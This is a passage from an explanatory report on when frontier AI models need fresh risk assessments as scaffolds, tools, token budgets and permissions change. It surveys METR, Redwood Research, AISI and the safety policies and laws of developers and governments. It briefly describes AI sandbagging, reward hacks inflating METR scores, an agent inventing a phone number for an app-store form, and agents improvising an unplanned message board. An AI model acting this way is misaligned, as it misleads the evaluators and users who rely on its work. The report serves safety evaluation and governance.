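AISI is working on the narrower problem of predicting the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones. It also hopes to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as the budget grows. This work would help evaluators account for increases in test-time compute, but not for tools that haven't been invented yet.

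In November 2025, METR included a margin for future progress in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then estimated how far OpenAI's models might progress in six months if past trends continued. It resampled its data many times, projected each sample forward and took a value near the top of the range. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR expected most projection methods to give less than 20 hours. It judged that agents at that level would still be unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to sustain themselves outside human control.

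The margin mainly covered new models, but METR also checked whether it had underestimated the existing one. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than its own, and raising the token budget beyond 5 million tokens helped only modestly. METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify, including one that the company had shared every technique it knew of that drastically improved performance.

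Progress soon used up most of the margin. In early 2026, METR's central estimate of the time horizon for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, close to the worst case it had projected for OpenAI's models. By November, the longest horizons had reached 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. These results show how quickly an assessment can go out of date, even with a fivefold margin. They do not refute the forecast, which covered one company for six months, and METR never said that agents become dangerous at 20 hours.

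METR now assesses developers repeatedly, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one set of exercises from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. Outside reviewers may also reject a developer's reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. This finding concerns Anthropic's argument, and the risk itself may still have been low.

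### When testers can stand in for attackers

To limit misuse, a developer needs to know only what likely attackers could do with a model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, bases its argument on this point. The developer hires a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers. If the team is at least as capable as the real attackers and cannot produce a dangerous result, the attackers probably can't either.

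Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each is likely to be more skilled. The team is weaker than the whole community that builds open-source scaffolds, but this may not matter, because when someone publishes a better scaffold, the red team can use it as easily as a terrorist can.

This argument assumes a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. For a deployment that changes, Redwood suggests either forecasting the improvements or treating the deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeating the evaluation at the start of each one with the latest scaffolds and training methods. The developer can respond to a bad result as long as the model remains secure on the developer's servers.

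So even this defence of elicitation requires reassessment when conditions change. A release evaluation can usefully bound the risk of misuse for a particular deployment, group of attackers and limited period, and a developer can state those bounds.

A red team cannot stand in for a model that sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs badly in tests. Redwood suggests fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task to bring out hidden ability, but notes that this could fail if, for instance, there are too few examples to train on or the model's best strategies are ones that people cannot demonstrate. METR suggests checking the evaluation with a "password-locked" model, which is trained to seem weak unless its prompt contains a password. If the evaluators cannot recover its full ability without the password, they might miss real sandbagging too.

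### Open and stolen weights

Repeating the evaluation, as Redwood proposes, does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer would need a red team that could match the entire machine-learning research community, including people who have not started work yet. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators lose their usual advantages. Evaluators can normally fine-tune a model or test a version without safety training, while outsiders can use only the public product. Once the weights are public, an attacker can do both.

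Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can reassess the model but cannot recall it or force users to keep its safeguards. A worrying result could only warn possible victims and influence the next release, so the original decision has to allow for every improvement that people might make while the model remains useful to attackers. This requires a much larger safety margin than a hosted model needs, and forecasts are too poor to establish how large it should be.

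For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend releasing systems in stages, beginning with trusted evaluators, and publishing weights only if the developer can show that doing so is safe. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that nobody has decided to accept the risk. A developer who relies on restricting a model later is therefore also relying on its weights not being stolen.

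Open weights make reassessment easier for outside researchers, who can test a model with new scaffolds without the developer's permission. Rodríguez and colleagues did this when they compared refusals with and without tools. Such testing helps people discover a danger but not contain it.

### What evaluations cannot establish

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that any margin can rest on evaluations alone, because no known method can show that evaluators have found everything a model can do. Sharkey and colleagues agree that behavioural tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. They hope researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's internal workings and show, for example, that it has no knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

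Many developers' plans depend on warning signs. A developer might expect a model to exploit known software flaws well before it can find new ones, and plan to add safeguards when the first ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the model might gain the second ability before the next test, or gain both abilities at once. A better scaffold could cause both to appear at once by improving performance on the easier and the harder task at the same time.

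Barnett and Thiergart partly agree with Redwood. They accept that evaluators can in principle assess misuse, because it depends only on abilities that people can elicit. But they think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook some threats or underestimate the model, and they doubt that evaluators can match a state's resources. The disagreement is partly about who the attackers are, since Redwood's 100 contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The evidence on token budgets supports Barnett and Thiergart's view of current practice, but it also shows that evaluators can fix some of the shortcomings cheaply.

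They see no comparable way, even in principle, to set a limit for a model acting on its own. Such a model may use abilities that no human tester found, and its good behaviour in a test may not continue elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations quotes the UK's institute as saying, similarly, that evaluations alone are not sufficient and that it will not designate any system "safe".

In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Such a list would also help show when an assessment has expired. If a developer assumed that no agent would have a payment account or more than 50 million tokens, the first customer to exceed either limit would be using the model in conditions the assessment did not cover.

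### Too many combinations to test

The main objection to reassessment is that nobody can test every combination of model, scaffold and permission. Ten optional tools can be switched on or off in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. With 20 scaffolds and four token budgets, there are 81,920 combinations. Running AISI's 71 cyber tasks once in each, at $10 per run, would cost about $58 million for each model.

The objection defeats both the demand to test everything and any developer's claim to have covered all later uses at release. Evaluators on both sides need ways to test fewer combinations, and several exist.

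Evaluators can test the strongest plausible configuration by giving the agent a large budget and every tool a customer might reasonably grant, then taking the best result from several scaffolds. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that evaluators need only a few runs to look for the best an agent can do, though they need many to measure average performance.

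Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were. The experiment cost about $1,000, but the tokens for developing the app cost $25. Nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which it would have had no reason to do in a sealed coding test.

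Even so, testing the strongest configuration shows only what an agent can do. An agent with fewer tools may be less capable but also less likely to refuse, so no single configuration is the worst case for safety behaviour. Developers therefore still need the broader tests that Gringras recommends.

Evaluators can also group similar permissions, for example into reading private data, sending messages to outsiders, making reversible changes, and making irreversible changes or payments. These four groups reduce the 1,024 combinations of tools to 2⁴ = 16 combinations of groups. An agent that already reads one customer database probably needs no new assessment to read another of similar sensitivity. If it can also send email, it can leak data from both, so evaluators have to consider the groups together. Grouping works badly if it hides a large difference in scale, such as between a $500 and a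 $5,000 refund limit.

A third way is to reassess only when a change is material. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances, including new plugins and scaffolds, but they also want auditing to be proportional to the system's capabilities and affordances. A minor change might need only a short check against the assumptions in the last assessment. This approach is weak because the organisation that wants to make the change often decides whether it is material.

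When a full test is unnecessary, evaluators can look only at what the change affects. Zhao and colleagues replay records of an agent's past work up to the first point where a new rule would have led to a different action, and run new tests only from there. In one experiment, this method reached the same decisions as a live test with half as many calls to the agent. It suits new restrictions better than new permissions, because the records include what an agent did before a restriction would have stopped it, but not what it would do if a new permission let it continue. To find that out, evaluators have to run the agent.

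Another approach is to oversee the organisation instead of each system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine a company's internal use of its models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should focus on the companies developing it. This gives a regulator fewer things to check, but the company still has to decide which changes to test.

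### When a new assessment lowers the estimate

Reassessment can also show that a model is less dangerous than its first scores suggested. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train models on tasks very similar to those in a benchmark, so a high score may not carry over to other tasks. Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks, and METR found that agents able to solve hour-long programming tasks could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

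Closer inspection of the same runs can also lower a score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted reward hacks as successes, and 2 hours 42 minutes when it did not. New safeguards can lower the risk while ability stays the same. If the shop brings back its clerk, the expected loss from refunds of up to $500 falls from $10,000 to $500 a month.

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to look for reductions of this kind, so METR's guidelines make it hard to discard a success. Evaluators who suspect that a model has memorised a task need specific evidence beyond a high score, such as long passages copied from a known solution. For other suspicious successes, they may change and rerun the task only if they find a clear bug, or if people who repeat it now find it much easier than before.

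## What safety policies and laws say about reassessment

Large developers set out when they will reassess a model's risk in safety policies that they write and can change themselves. The European Union and some US states have added legal duties to reassess. These policies and laws use several kinds of trigger. Suppose the online shop stops asking a clerk to approve refunds and lets its agent pay them directly.

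- A trigger based on new models or more training compute misses the change, because the model is the same.
- A trigger based on time catches it at the next scheduled assessment, which may be months away.
- A trigger based on incidents catches it after the agent has paid the wrong people.
- A trigger based on new tools and permissions can catch it beforehand, provided that someone tells the assessor.

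One shop's refunds are far too small to fall under rules about catastrophes, but the triggers would differ in the same way if a bank or government agency gave its agents more authority.

### Anthropic's regular reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, bases reassessment mainly on a schedule. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company has to publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly released models and the riskiest of its internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. In the second case, it has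 30 days to publish.

None of these triggers mentions new tools, scaffolds or permissions for an existing model. The regular report should still cover such changes, because it includes every released model whether or not the model has changed, but possibly only months later. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic gave a model a new tool the day after that date and published its next report six months after the last, up to about seven months could pass before the public saw an assessment that included the tool.

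Access matters more in the policy's thresholds, the levels at which Anthropic thinks developers need stronger safeguards. One of the four thresholds concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if its users gave it more access. How Anthropic uses a model also matters, because its reports must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic changes a safeguard that a Risk Report described, it must track the change and, if it is noteworthy, disclose it, usually in the next report.

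Anthropic's current policy requires it to report capability tests but sets no rules for the scaffolds, tools or token budgets used in them. Until October 2024, the policy called for tests every three months, an elicitation effort using 1% of compute and a sixfold buffer below the danger level. Anthropic then replaced the elicitation figure and the buffer with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers and to estimate informally how much further progress would add. It also changed the trigger for testing to either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in methods, or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements". Davidson and colleagues use that term for tools and scaffolds as well as fine-tuning, so the 2024 rule came closer than the current one to treating a better scaffold as a reason to retest.

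Anthropic loosened the schedule because three-month deadlines had led its staff to test often rather than thoroughly. In the same month, according to its policy page, the company admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late. Some had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have missed much. But it could report the delay only because its policy set a fixed interval, whereas a promise to retest "as needed" sets no deadline.

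Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, had a similar schedule, with tests planned for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company replaced these intervals with periodic testing in the February 2025 edition and said it would try to give models suitable scaffolding, so that the tests reflect systems people are likely to build. It has revised the framework again since then.

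### OpenAI's trigger for significant new features

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is much more explicit about scaffolds. Its tests are supposed to approximate everything a likely attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI commits to using the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If it plans to release the weights, it should also fine-tune the model. It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, and it promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. The framework does not specify a token budget, so even a test in an excellent scaffold could use far fewer tokens than an attacker could afford.

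OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to agents that substantially extend what AI can do (including some it uses only internally) and to updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The framework also covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model". The framework's examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. A tool that let a released model operate customers' computers would probably count as a significant new feature.

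However, the change requires a new assessment only if it makes OpenAI's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. So the company that wants to launch the feature also decides whether it needs a new assessment. To challenge that decision, an outsider would need to know what the earlier report assumed.

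A footnote on fine-tuning is harder to defend. If OpenAI finds that a model is below its "High" danger level, versions it fine-tunes from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe they are significantly more capable. The further training that helped so much in METR's GPT-4 experiment was a much bigger step than most updates, but it shows why someone should test a fine-tuned version before concluding that there is no reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

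OpenAI defines some of its danger levels in terms of tools, including the "Critical" level for cybersecurity that GPT-6 Astra reached. In biology, a model can reach "Critical" if it could complete the whole production of a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment. Evaluating a bare model cannot show whether it meets either definition. OpenAI also accepts restricted permissions as a safeguard, arguing that a model without the necessary connections cannot carry out the harm, but that reasoning fails once someone adds those connections.

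OpenAI may also reconsider its safeguards because of what another developer does, even if its own model has not changed. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI said it wanted the framework to reflect the environments in which future models operate as well as the models' capabilities.

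### The European code and the state laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists new tools as a reason to reassess a model. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as likely attackers could, and must test it in conditions that match its expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

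For each model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include access to additional tools, more test-time compute, serious incidents and material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed.

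Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a tool uses no training compute, so a bank that connects a model to its payment system does not take on those duties, which stay with the model's developer. Other parts of the AI Act may still apply to the bank.

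California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but they explain in their own framework how they decide what counts as substantial. The law sets no standard for scaffolds or token budgets. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, but that duty is separate from reassessing the model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027.

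| Document | Scaffolds, tools and compute in tests | What leads to a new assessment | Changes that others make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No specific rule | Three to six months passing; a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Covered only by the regular report |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Best available scaffolds and highest settings; no token figure | A new frontier model; a more capable agent; significant new features; unexpectedly large gains | Better elicitation techniques lead to a review "as needed" |
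| EU code | Must match likely attackers and expected use | Material changes in tools, compute, ability or use; serious incidents; for leading models, usually six months passing | Can count, but the developer has to act |
| SB 53 | The developer describes its own methods | A new or substantially modified model | No duty to reassess |

A developer might raise a released agent's token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. In AISI's cyber tests, an increase of that size made time horizons six or seven times as long. Anthropic's policy would not require a separate analysis, because the model is not new. The EU code would require the developer to complete an assessment before raising the limit if the change was material. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it had not modified the model.

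Under OpenAI's framework, the need for reassessment would depend on the release tests. If OpenAI had already tested the agent with 50 million tokens, the old report would still apply, but if it had stopped at 2.5 million, the report would describe a weaker agent than the one customers now had. Strict testing rules therefore mean that fewer later changes need a new assessment. Under a policy with neither a testing standard nor a trigger for new tools, reassessment depends on the schedule.

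If a bank lets its agents make payments without approval, none of the four documents requires the bank to do anything. The EU code might require the developer to respond if many customers did the same and the developer found out. To find out, it would need to monitor how customers use its models, which is much easier when the models run on its own servers than when anyone can download the weights.

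OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements. Under the framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This resembles Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers list their assumptions. The idea is promising, but its value depends on how specific the conditions are. A customer or auditor could check a fixed limit on tokens or payments, but nobody can check a warning that "capabilities may improve".

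The document also sets a lower threshold for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A new permission is more likely to enable harm at the lower threshold. An agent with access to one hospital network or payment system could plausibly cause that much harm, even if it could do nothing elsewhere.

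### METR's conditional judgement

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which included a fivefold margin for future progress, is also an example of an assessment with stated conditions. In November 2025, METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". The judgement covered the risks of much faster AI research and of agents outside human control, but not misuse.

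METR had already concluded that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to create either danger. It defined incremental development as a gain no larger than that from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in affordances or architecture that bears on risk. A model that scored no higher than GPT-5 could therefore fall outside the definition if OpenAI gave it sufficiently dangerous new access.

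METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including two about access. OpenAI said it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work and did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. The company could reverse either policy quickly, without retraining anything.

If it did, METR's argument would no longer show that the risk was low, though the risk might still be low. The measured time horizon would still be valid for the scaffold and token budget that METR used, but someone would have to reassess what that horizon implies about risk. For example, METR thought that agents at the projected level could not acquire, maintain and defend the resources they would need to operate independently. If a company gave an agent a funded account and its own servers, the agent would no longer have to acquire them, and the remaining question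 would be whether it could maintain and defend them.

METR does not say which changes are "risk-critical". Many real changes fall somewhere between access to one employee's calendar, which almost certainly isn't risk-critical, and unsupervised control of a developer's security systems, which almost certainly is. METR would also have to learn that a change had happened, and its report describes no procedure for OpenAI to notify it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says this review dealt only with confidential information and did not alter the conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

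METR's six-month forecast also assumed that OpenAI would not make an exceptional breakthrough or increase its computing power unusually fast. METR says it will define future forecasts by inputs, such as time and compute, because a promise that small gains in ability bring little risk is nearly circular. A list of permitted tools and accounts would fit this approach, since a developer knows which ones it has connected to a model before it knows what the model will do with them.

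Repeating such an evaluation can be quick. On 12 November, eight days after first giving METR access, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version it had named as final. METR collected its main results again and still published that month. It already had the tasks, the scaffold and the people to check the runs, as would be the case for a reassessment after a new tool is added.

### What developers have done

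A written trigger for reassessment doesn't show that anyone has acted on it, but Anthropic's schedule has at least produced reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several models, including Mythos 5. The report argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when Anthropic uses them internally, so much of it is about the company's internal monitoring and restrictions. It takes access into account in reassessing risk, but Anthropic produced it on schedule rather than in response to a trigger.

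In February 2026, Anthropic published another assessment, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The model's greater capability triggered the report, because Anthropic had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined web research, a browser it could operate and a command line. OpenAI treated it as "High" for biological risk as a precaution and added safeguards before the launch. The new tools played a part in that decision, but the product also used a newly trained model, so the case does not show that tools alone would have led to the same decision.

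OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a better example of reassessing models according to what they can access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed changes first. On 18 August, a significant number were still paused.

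OpenAI also began to base its monitoring on both a model's tools and its ability. Before the incident, it had focused monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be at the "Critical" level, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which helps explain why a developer might limit it.

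These measures covered OpenAI's own research, mostly on unreleased models, and came after the damage. OpenAI could have acted earlier, in June, but its staff let an evaluation continue even though they knew that the agents had improvised a message board, an unplanned affordance.

Outsiders have often done the retesting of released models in new scaffolds or with larger token budgets. Google's Project Zero retested GPT-4 Turbo, METR retested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and AISI retested many models at up to 50 million tokens. These groups could publish their findings, but only the developers could restrict the models.
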